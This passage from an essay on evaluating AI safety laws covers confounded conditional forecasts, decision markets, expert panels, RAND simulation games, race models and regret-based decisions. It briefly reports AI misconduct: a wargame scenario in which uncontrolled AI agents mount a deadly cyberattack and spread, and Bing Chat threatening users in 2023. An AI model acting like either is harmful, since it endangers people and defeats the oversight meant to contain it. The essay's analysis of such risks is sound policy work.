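| Risk of an incident without the law | 40% | 10% |
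| Risk of an incident with the law | 30% | 5% |

Out of 100 possible futures, 50 have high danger, and the law passes in 40 of them. The other 50 have low danger, and the law passes in 10. If the law passes, there is therefore a 40/50, or 80%, chance that the danger is high. If it fails, that chance is only 20%. The two conditional forecasts should be:

- with the law: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
- without the law: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

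Both forecasts are correct, but a legislator who subtracts one from the other will wrongly conclude that the law raises the risk by 9 percentage points. In the futures where the law passes, the risk without it would have been 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%, so the law lowers the risk there by 9 points. The difference between the forecasts combines this reduction with an 18-point gap (−9 + (34 − 16) = +9), which exists only because legislators tend to act when the danger is high. Self-selection distorted the comparison of audited and unaudited developers in the same way.

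Better forecasters wouldn't help, since these forecasts are already perfect. The evaluator has to ask a different question, such as what the forecasts are at each level of danger, which would give 30% against 40% and 5% against 10%. She would need to define those levels in advance by something observable, such as models' scores on a hacking test the month before the vote. She would also have to account for anything else that influences both the vote and the risk.

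She could instead ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the law passed. High danger would then be equally likely with or without the law, so the forecasts would be 17.5% with the law and 25% without it. The difference, −7.5 points, is the law's true average effect. But if the coin toss is imaginary, she can't reward forecasters for accuracy.

### Decision markets and the unpaid bet

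In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price reflects how likely they think the event is. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. A *decision market* has a separate market for each option, and the decision maker compares their prices. She then picks one option and cancels the bets on the rest, because nobody will find out what would have happened under them.

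Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that these cancelled bets give experts a reason to lie. In their example, a manager will hire whichever of two programmers, A or B, the markets favour. The markets give A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%.

If the expert corrects A's figure to 70%, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's figure was already right. If she also lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A instead of the better programmer, and the expert earns a reward for improving A's forecast.

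To remove this incentive, the manager has to choose partly at random and adjust the rewards. If option a has probability dₐ of being chosen, the manager multiplies an expert's score for that option by 1/dₐ. An option with a 5% chance therefore earns 20 times the normal score when it is chosen. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the expert's expected reward for each forecast doesn't depend on the option's chance of being chosen, so she gains nothing by steering the decision.

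Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring system of this kind can work unless every option has some chance of being chosen. The random choice also deals with the confounding in the audit example, because if a public draw decides whether the law passes, its passage doesn't reveal anything legislators knew about the danger.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), which designs such markets with tradable contracts, notes that the decision maker can give the option with the best forecast most of the probability in the lottery. But a small chance for any option is expensive for whoever pays the experts, because the multiplier is one divided by that chance. It is 20 at 5% and 1,000 at 0.1%, so the largest possible payout grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

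For a national AI law, even a 5% chance means legislators must be willing to enact the option that looks worse. They might accept this for a pilot scheme or the order in which developers start audits, but it is hard to imagine them accepting it for a ban on training a dangerous model.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding the lottery by scoring forecasters against observable proxies for the consequences, so their rewards no longer depend on which option the decision maker picks. The idea comes from *peer prediction*, which uses other people's answers as a proxy for a truth nobody can observe. This could work well if the forecasters have independent information, but their agreement is a poor substitute for an observed outcome if they all share the same mistaken belief about audits.

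Experts could also just recommend an option. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a later article by Chen, Kash and colleagues, considers both recommendations and predictions. A recommendation may be all that a legislator wants, but it is of little use to an evaluator because it doesn't include an estimate of how much difference the policy would make.

#### The dispute over futarchy

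Hanson's larger proposal, *futarchy*, is a form of government that adopts the policies markets expect to most improve an agreed measure of welfare. Its critics have raised the confounding problem for a decade. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a simple example in which such a government makes the wrong decision.

The argument resumed in 2025, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight published *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Dynomight argues that even if conditional markets gave flawless conditional probabilities, "conditional probabilities are the wrong thing". An outcome might have a 90% chance if we see that a policy has been adopted, but that chance could be different if we choose to adopt the policy ourselves.

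Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, with *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. He points out that he and others had already noted that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. Dynomight had also suggested random decisions in 2022. The two therefore disagree less about the mathematics than the titles of their posts suggest. The remaining question is how often a real government would let chance decide, and Dynomight seems to have the stronger argument for large AI laws.

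*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* observes that earlier critics relied on a hidden cause outside the market, such as a geopolitical event. A market can also create the problem itself. A trader betting on the results of an audit law knows her bet will count only if the market ends up favouring the law. If it does, other traders will probably have had good news about audits, so she should bid higher than her own information justifies.

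Traders may also care more about the decision than the bet. Chen and colleagues exclude such outside interests from their model, but a developer that expects an audit law to cost it $50 million could afford to lose $1 million making the law look harmful. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes related attacks on markets that organisations use to judge proposals by their effect on a token's value. A proposer can push up the price that favours their proposal without creating matching value. Most proposed defences need human reviewers, which brings back some of the discretion that the market was supposed to replace.

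### Choosing and combining experts

An evaluator who can't run a market can ask a panel of experts, but must then decide how much weight to give each one. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that bases the weights on a test rather than on seniority.

Each expert first answers *seed questions*, whose answers the evaluator knows but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value only 5% of the time and above the high value only 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, the true answer should be below the range about once, in the lower half nine times, in the upper half nine times and above the range once. Three invented experts might do as follows.

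| Expert | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The calibration score is the p-value from a test of whether the expert's ranges are right. Cooke multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. In the table, the second expert would get about a tenth of the first one's weight if their ranges were equally narrow, and the third would hardly count.

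Seed questions for AI might cover how long developers took to repair faults last year, or how many incidents they reported. But the evaluator wants to know the effect of a law, and she has no seed questions about the effects of laws because nobody knows the answers. An expert may predict repair times very well without knowing how a board of directors will react to an auditor. Cooke's test can at least identify experts who are far too confident.

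In the *Delphi method*, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity prevents the most famous expert from setting the result. But agreement in the last round can mean either that the experts learned from each other or that those with outlying answers gave in to the majority. An evaluator should keep the first-round answers, since these show how much the experts disagreed before they saw the summary.

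The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, uses *conditional trees* to find questions about earlier events whose answers would most change experts' forecasts of a distant outcome. Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%, and the chance that auditors will catch a developer hiding a serious fault by 2029 at 20%. If auditors did catch one, her forecast would rise to 20%, and otherwise it would fall to 7.5%. The expected size of the change is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 percentage points. If a new benchmark record would move her forecast by only half a point, the question about auditors is a better use of the evaluator's time.

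A tree like this can also help choose an intermediate outcome, because it shows which ones the experts think are connected to the harm. The connection is still a matter of opinion, and the expected change in their forecast is not a causal effect. For example, if auditors uncover a hidden fault, an expert is right to become more worried, but the auditors haven't made a catastrophe more likely.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025, surveys AI specialists repeatedly over several years. An evaluator could use such a panel to collect forecasts of what would happen without a policy, long before a legislature considers it. She could also check whether the panel's forecast of incidents falls when a law unexpectedly passes, much as researchers look for a jump in a share price in an event study. But if the forecast fell from 40 incidents to 35, the change would measure only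 the effect the panel expects the law to have.

### How well forecasters have done on AI

In 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts predicted risks and developments. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also greatly underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

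An event with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happens, so one miss wouldn't prove much. Several misses in the same direction are more worrying, because an evaluator can't average them away. If forecasters underestimate how fast AI will develop, their forecasts of a future without a policy will tend to be too optimistic, and almost any safety policy will look worse than it is.

The clearest forecasts about AI policies concern biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most experts didn't expect that result until after 2030, but a model had achieved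 it by the spring of 2025.

The forecasts were for 2028, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert expected the risk to fall back to about 0.4% if governments made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers kept their models closed and hard to misuse.

The fall from 1.5% to 0.4% is another difference between conditional forecasts, so it doesn't necessarily mean that these safeguards would remove most of the added risk. A government might introduce strict DNA screening because of a recent near miss, which would make the screening a sign of danger, or because it is unusually competent, in which case it would probably handle other risks better too. The experts may have ignored these reasons and imagined that the safeguards simply appeared, which would make their answers closer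 to estimates of the safeguards' effect. The evaluator would have to specify that assumption in the question.

Events are unlikely to show whether the experts were right, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely at either level of risk (86% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 96% if it is 0.4%).

Forecasters can be tested on intermediate steps much sooner. Before the results of a laboratory trial with 153 novices came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most of the forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

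This revision suggests that AI helped less in the trial than the forecasters had expected, whereas they had underestimated its benchmark scores. People can underestimate how well a model will score on a test and still overestimate what a novice will do with the model, so an evaluator shouldn't correct every AI forecast upwards by the same amount.

The participants also estimated that if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. This is useful to a regulator because it links a result she can measure in eight weeks to a harm she hopes to prevent. The participants' forecasts also moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's answers. They now shared real data, but they may also have copied each other, so the narrower range doesn't by itself show that the forecasts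 became more accurate.

### Simulation games

Forecasters answer the questions they are given and can easily overlook how rivals will react to a rule. In a simulation game, people play those rivals. Intelligence Rising, for example, is a tabletop game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The teams choose what to research, whom to cooperate with and how to respond to crises.

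The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, drawing on 43 games over four years, describe races between the teams as destabilising. Players often made international agreements but then had trouble keeping them, and the security of AI systems against hackers repeatedly affected the outcome. These observations depend partly on what the facilitators remembered and thought important.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Between 10 and 16 people spend two hours in a fictional meeting of the president's national security team. They discuss a crisis, receive worse news, and discuss it again. Girven, one of the researchers, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours.

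| Scenario | Crisis | Runs | What the recommendations depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | 4 | Who was behind the attack |
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme, then an American company claims to have reached AGI | 6 | Whether being first brings a lasting advantage, and how great the safety risks are |
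| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | 10 | Whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them |

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe a simulation game in which an attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and the players didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, the players thought the United States should treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to stop the AI from spreading. They couldn't do both, so they asked for a much faster way to identify the source of an attack.

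The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In every run they wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could. These findings are useful for planning, since a legislator could check today whether anyone has the authority and the technical means to do this.

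The other two reports also reached practical conclusions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players wanted the government to be able to check independently what companies claim about AI.

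None of this measures what a policy would achieve. The players in Robot Insurgency said they needed faster attribution, but no run compared a government with faster attribution to one without it. Smith and colleagues put off judging which policies are best until the same scenario has been run enough times.

Even comparing the existing runs would be difficult. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. If the fourth group had chosen a more cautious response, the cause could have been the players' experience, the changed scenario or one persuasive player.

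Random assignment could fix some of these problems. If RAND had used the same scenario in all 52 runs and included a law requiring outside audits in 26 of them, chosen at random, it could have detected a much smaller effect than any experiment on six developers could.

But the measured effect would be on how people behave in a two-hour game. Players don't lose their jobs or their company's money, and officials who have never run an AI developer may be poor at imagining how one would respond to an audit. The designer also decides what an audit does in the game. If the rules state that an audit halves the chance of an accident, accidents in the game will fall by about half, and the evaluator will learn nothing about real accidents.

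Simulation games are better for showing what could happen than for estimating how often it will. If a player finds a loophole in an audit law, perhaps by moving the riskiest training to a subsidiary, a single run proves the loophole exists. Legislators can close it without knowing how many companies would have used it.

### A race with one uncertain number

A formal model makes the designer's assumptions explicit. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to study a race between two identical countries. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff A, while the other receives B. In the model, accelerated AGI is riskier, and both countries agree on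 the benefits and risks.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the result depends on the risk. Let A = 100 and B = 20. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance is 80%. AGI from an accelerated programme reduces both countries' payoffs by D, because an accident would harm everyone.

If neither country accelerates, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, minus 0.8 × D for the risk. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of D.

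| Who accelerates | D = 20 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country | 68 | 52 |
| Only the rival | 20 | 4 |
| Both countries | 40 | 20 |

If D is 20, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 68 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 40 rather than 20 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 40 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

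If D is 40, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (60 against 52) and by accelerating if its rival accelerates (20 against 4). The two countries could settle on both holding back or both accelerating, depending on what each expects of the other.

Suppose someone proposes an agreement in which both countries promise to hold back and inspectors confirm that they do, with no penalty for breaking the promise. If D is 40, the agreement could work very well, because neither country wants to accelerate once it knows that the other isn't. If D is 20, each country gains 8 by breaking the agreement, so it fails without a penalty larger than 8. The dividing line is D = 30, where accelerating alone brings exactly 60.

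This matches the general result of Abraham and colleagues that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. If the perceived risks exceed the advantage, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Nobody knows whether D is closer to 20 or 40, and the two countries may not agree. Suppose one believes it is 20 and the other believes it is 40. The first will accelerate whatever the second does. The second, if it understands this, will accelerate too, because it prefers 20 to 4. An agreement without penalties therefore fails even though one side was willing to keep it, so Abraham and colleagues want coordination to rest on common knowledge of the risks.

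The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about the same two quantities. Predd and colleagues report that those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead over China to reach an understanding with it. In the model's terms, the first group thought A − B was large and the second thought D was large. Evidence about the dangers of AGI, unlike more game theory, might settle which group was right. So far, much of that evidence consists of expert forecasts.

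The model also assumes that exactly one country always develops AGI, so it can't be used to assess a treaty meant to delay or prevent AGI. It treats each government as controlling its country's companies, which leaves out the question of whether an audit law would change what a developer does.

Changing the available choices can change the result as well. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage in a model of the American and Chinese race. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth in this model, but the two countries sabotage each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the basic description of the race. A legislator who sees a race model cited for or against a treaty should ask for the value of D at which the recommendation would reverse, and for evidence that the real value is on the side that supports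 the recommendation.

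## Deciding when the evidence stays weak

Regulators can also make good use of weak data by asking how large D must be before a recommendation reverses. For example, a regulator might have to renew, change or drop an audit law after one year of incident reports. With only six developers, she is unlikely to have a statistically significant result by then, but she can work out how strong the evidence must be to justify each choice.

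### One incident instead of four

Suppose the regulator expects the six invented developers to report a total of four serious incidents in a year without audits, and two if audits halve the number. In the first audited year they report one. If incidents occur independently, the number per year follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the probability of k incidents is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where λ is the expected number. If audits do nothing, the probability of one incident or none is e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4), or about 0.09. This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result isn't statistically significant.

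The regulator needs the probability that audits work. The probability of exactly one incident is 2e⁻² = 0.27 if audits halve the expected number and 4e⁻⁴ = 0.073 if they do nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 3.7. Suppose she began with a probability of 0.3 that audits halve incidents and 0.7 that they do nothing. Her odds that audits work rise from 0.43 to 1.58, and her probability from 0.3 to 0.61, even though the result failed the usual significance test.

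This answer depends on where she started, and on whether developers still report the same share of their incidents. That share might fall once developers know auditors will read the log, or rise because auditors find incidents the developers' own staff missed.

| Probability before the audits | Reporting unchanged | Share reported has halved | Share reported has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
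| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

If the share of incidents reported has halved, she should have expected two reports if audits had no effect and one if they worked, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.4. If the share has fallen to a third of what it was, a single report is very slight evidence against audits. The third column also applies if reporting is unchanged but better training methods would have halved the number of incidents anyway.

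If she thinks reporting is equally likely to be unchanged or to have halved, she should average the probabilities of one report in the two cases. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and a final probability of 0.44.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose audits of all six developers cost $40 million a year and each serious incident costs the public $50 million. If audits halve incidents, from four a year to two, they save $100 million a year, so they are worth having if the probability that they work is above 40/100, or 0.4. The regulator should keep them if that probability is 0.61 and drop them if it is 0.37. A change in reporting can therefore reverse her decision, while the difference between p-values of 0.09 and 0.05 doesn't particularly matter.

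Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects to using significance tests for such choices. The convention allows a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment and a 10–20% chance of missing a good one, and he finds no reason in the theory for either figure. The test also doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do. He writes mainly about medicine, but the problem is worse here. Only a year with no incidents would be significant (p = 0.018). If audits halve incidents, the chance of such a year is still only 14%, so a regulator who required significance would drop useful audits 86% of the time.

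Manski prefers to judge a decision rule by its *regret*, which is the probability of a mistake multiplied by what the mistake costs. Keeping useless audits for another year wastes $40 million. Dropping useful ones loses $60 million, because they would have saved $100 million and cost $40 million.

| Keep audits if the first year has | Regret if audits do nothing | Regret if audits halve incidents |
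|---|---|---|
| no incidents | $0.7 million | $51.9 million |
| at most 1 | $3.7 million | $35.6 million |
| at most 2 | $9.5 million | $19.4 million |
| at most 3 | $17.3 million | $8.6 million |
| at most 4 | $25.2 million | $3.2 million |

The *minimax-regret* rule, the one with the smallest worst case ($17.3 million), is here to keep audits after at most three incidents. The regulator doesn't need a prior probability to use it, which is attractive when nobody can defend one. But it gives a far-fetched possibility as much weight as a likely one. A regulator with good grounds for her prior of 0.3 should keep audits only after at most two incidents. Under either rule, she would keep audits after one incident.

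### A range of effects

The regulator has so far assumed that she knows how many incidents to expect without audits. With *partial identification*, she starts from what she can learn from the data without such an assumption, and reports every effect that remains possible.

Suppose three of the six developers volunteer to be audited, and one of them has a serious incident during the year, as do two of the three unaudited developers. If all six had been audited, the one incident among the volunteers would still have happened, and anywhere from zero to three of the other developers could have had one, for a total of 1 to 4 developers with an incident. If none had been audited, the same reasoning gives 2 to 5. The effect of auditing all six, compared with auditing none, is therefore between 1 − 5 = −4 and 4 − 2 = +2 developers with an incident.

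This range assumes only that an audit of one developer doesn't affect the others. It always includes zero, because the regulator never observes the missing outcomes. The range would be just as wide in percentage terms with six thousand developers, so the regulator can narrow it only by adding assumptions.

| Added assumption | Effect of auditing all six, in developers with an incident |
|---|---|
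| None | −4 to +2 |
| An audit never causes an incident | −4 to 0 |
| Volunteers would do at least as well as the others, if all were audited or none were | −2 to +2 |
| Both | −2 to 0 |

Applying the two groups' incident rates to all six developers gives an estimated effect of −2. If the volunteers were already safer companies, the table shows that the effect is −2 at best.

The statistician William Cochran thought a similar approach to missing survey answers gave ranges too wide to be useful. Manski replies that stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe. He calls this the *law of decreasing credibility*. A wide range is frustrating, but a legislator can at least see which assumption she would have to accept to get a narrower one.

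An evaluator can loosen the parallel trends assumption in the same way. In the earlier before-and-after example, difference-in-differences gave an effect of −1 incident per developer. If the audited group's trend could have differed from the control group's by up to 0.5 incidents without audits, the effect is between −1.5 and −0.5. If it could have differed by up to 1.5, the range is −2.5 to +0.5, and the evaluator no longer knows whether audits helped. She can report that the estimate shows a reduction only if the trends would have differed by less than one incident.

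Manski and Pepper, in *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, used limits of this kind to study state laws on carrying guns in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Under some assumptions, the data didn't show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. Under others, the laws increased some crimes and reduced others. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* uses data on American states from 1975 and 1977, and finds that some assumptions imply the death penalty increases homicide while others imply it deters it. Fifty states and reliable counts of murders were not enough to establish whether the death penalty raises or lowers homicide, so evaluators of AI laws should expect at least as much trouble.

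Several wide ranges can sometimes combine into a narrow one. In one of Manski's examples, data from three clinicians give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for a patient's chance of survival. If the true figure is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%. The two widest ranges alone determine this result. An evaluator could combine evidence from several audit schemes in the same way, but only if she had reason to think that audits work equally well in all of them.

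If the regulator can treat developers differently, minimax regret often favours auditing only some of them. With the widest range above, and ignoring costs, up to four extra developers could have incidents if nobody is audited, and up to two if everybody is. Under Manski's formula, the regulator should audit 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds, of the developers. Auditing four of the six reduces the worst expected loss to 1.3 extra developers with incidents, and leaves two unaudited for comparison. However, those two might exploit their rivals' delays, which the formula doesn't account for.

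### When waiting is worth it

Evidence is valuable to a regulator only if it could change her decision. Before the audit law, she put the probability that audits work at 0.3, so a year of audits had an expected value of 0.3 × $100 million − $40 million = −$10 million. On those figures alone, she would reject the law.

But she would also learn from a trial year. Suppose she introduced audits for one year and kept them only if there were at most two incidents. She would have a 68% chance of keeping them if they work and a 24% chance if they don't. The expected gain in each later year is 0.3 × 0.68 × $60 million − 0.7 × 0.24 × $40 million, or about $5.5 million. The trial would pay for itself within two years, even though she thinks audits probably do nothing.

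Perfect knowledge would be worth 0.3 × $60 million = $18 million a year to her, because she would introduce audits only if they worked. She should therefore pay at most $18 million for a study for each year in which she could use the answer. The calculation also assumes that she can end the audits. If legislators won't repeal them, the trial year is the first of many, each with an expected loss of $10 million.

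Now suppose legislators start with a 0.6 probability that audits work, and a study will settle the question in a year whether or not they act. If they wait, they lose the expected value of a year of audits, which is $20 million, but they avoid paying for a system that the study might show to be useless. If setting up the system costs S and they can't recover the money, waiting saves 0.4 × S on average, so it is worthwhile only if S is more than $50 million.

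Rare disasters strengthen the case against waiting. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $20 billion, which working audits would halve. This adds 0.6 × 0.005 × $20 billion = $60 million to the expected value of the first year, so S would have to exceed $200 million. We would also learn almost nothing about that risk from a year of waiting, as the rule of three showed. Waiting makes sense when a study is likely to produce results soon and the measure is expensive to undo, but it makes little sense when only the measure itself would produce the evidence.

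### The dispute over standards of proof

The International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the regulator's problem an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce a risk. These two mistakes are the columns of the regret table. Naming both is useful because each side of the debate tends to mention only one, but a legislator can't tell from this which is worse.

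In September 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, 17 academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. Their best argument is that a major law aimed at a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. They also proposed a blueprint that matches possible future findings to policy responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears.

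Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. A clean record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and oil companies used demands for more evidence to postpone regulation for decades.

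Their main proposal separates *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. A lack of information can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which will produce the missing information.

The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, incident reporting and perhaps a register of capable models, though Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals gave regulators no specific role. It is harder to agree on which rules impose little burden. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is fair. But they also treat outside risk assessments as process rules, and such assessments can take months and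 delay a release. They answer that leading developers have already promised similar work, which would make the rule a light burden for those companies but also limit its effect on them.

Letting the required probability depend on the cost is more useful. A reporting duty that costs $2 million a year and might save $20 million is worthwhile if the chance of that saving is at least 10%. The audits in the invented example needed 40%. A high standard of proof is reasonable for a rule that would stop a company from releasing a model, but hard to justify for one that makes it keep a log.

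Another objection is that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, and Sayash Kapoor making this argument. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a precise prior for a catastrophe, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, which is also a guess. Manski's methods are for regulators who can list the possibilities but can't defend probabilities for them.

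Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 academics had company ties that the statement didn't disclose. Readers should know this, but it doesn't refute the argument.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) widened the definition of evidence to include historical comparisons, modelling and simulations alongside observed harm. The governor had requested the report in the same month as his veto, and Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, was also the first author of the 2024 statement. The report notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive damage. It adds that the chance to act can pass. The designers of the early internet built it for a small, trusted community, and its security weaknesses became very hard to remove.

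The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do, and nobody has one for advanced AI. In all of the report's cautionary cases (tobacco, fossil fuels and internet security), the early warnings also turned out to be right. A fair sample would include technologies that alarmed experts and then did little harm. The report's cases are better evidence for making companies disclose what they know than for any estimate of how dangerous AI is.

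By 2025, much of the group behind the 2024 statement was arguing in the journal *Science* that policy should help produce evidence faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* also describes their hope that governments will help scientists reach a consensus. This is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted.

### Writing a law that someone can evaluate

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions on 15 measures meant to produce evidence about the risks of AI. The United States had only one fully in place, a government AI institute. State laws have since added several more, including incident reports in California, registration in New York and outside audits in Illinois. But evaluators need further provisions to judge whether a law has reduced those risks, and the new laws are weaker on these.

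The first is a *baseline*, a record that starts before the duty takes effect. California's law didn't provide one, and Illinois will have one only because California's reports happened to start earlier. Legislators could create one deliberately by making developers keep the log for a year before the other requirements apply. A lottery or staggered start would add a comparison group.

Incident reports also have to be uniform. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Different deadlines matter less than different definitions or a change in how many incidents developers notice. To detect such a change, a law could have an independent team look for incidents and check them against the developer's log. If the developer had logged six of the ten incidents the team finds, the share reported is about 60%. Repeating the check after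 the audits begin would show the regulator which column of the first table to use.

Researchers then need to see the data. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state's emergency office will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. This protects trade secrets and security, but it combines six developers' reports into a single total, so nobody outside the government could compare one developer with another. Replacing names with codes wouldn't hide the identities of six well-known companies for long. A better solution would be to let approved researchers work with the full reports under a duty of confidentiality.

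Finally, a law needs a date by which someone must decide whether it has worked. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but that review doesn't address whether the rules prevent incidents. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate the whole regulation by August 2029 and every four years after that.

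A review is more useful if legislators state beforehand which results would lead them to keep, change or end the law, much as the 2024 blueprint would do for risks. With the invented costs, they might announce that audits will continue if the first year has at most three incidents. Developers who dislike audits would then have a reason to report a fourth incident, and those who market themselves on their safety record would have a reason to hide it, so the log would still need the independent check.

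Legislators also have to decide what happens if they can't agree at the review. An expiry clause ends the audits unless legislators renew them, while an ordinary review leaves the audits in place unless legislators repeal them. In the example, wrongly ending the audits costs $60 million a year and wrongly keeping them costs $40 million, so if the audits seem as likely to be worth keeping as not, they should continue by default.
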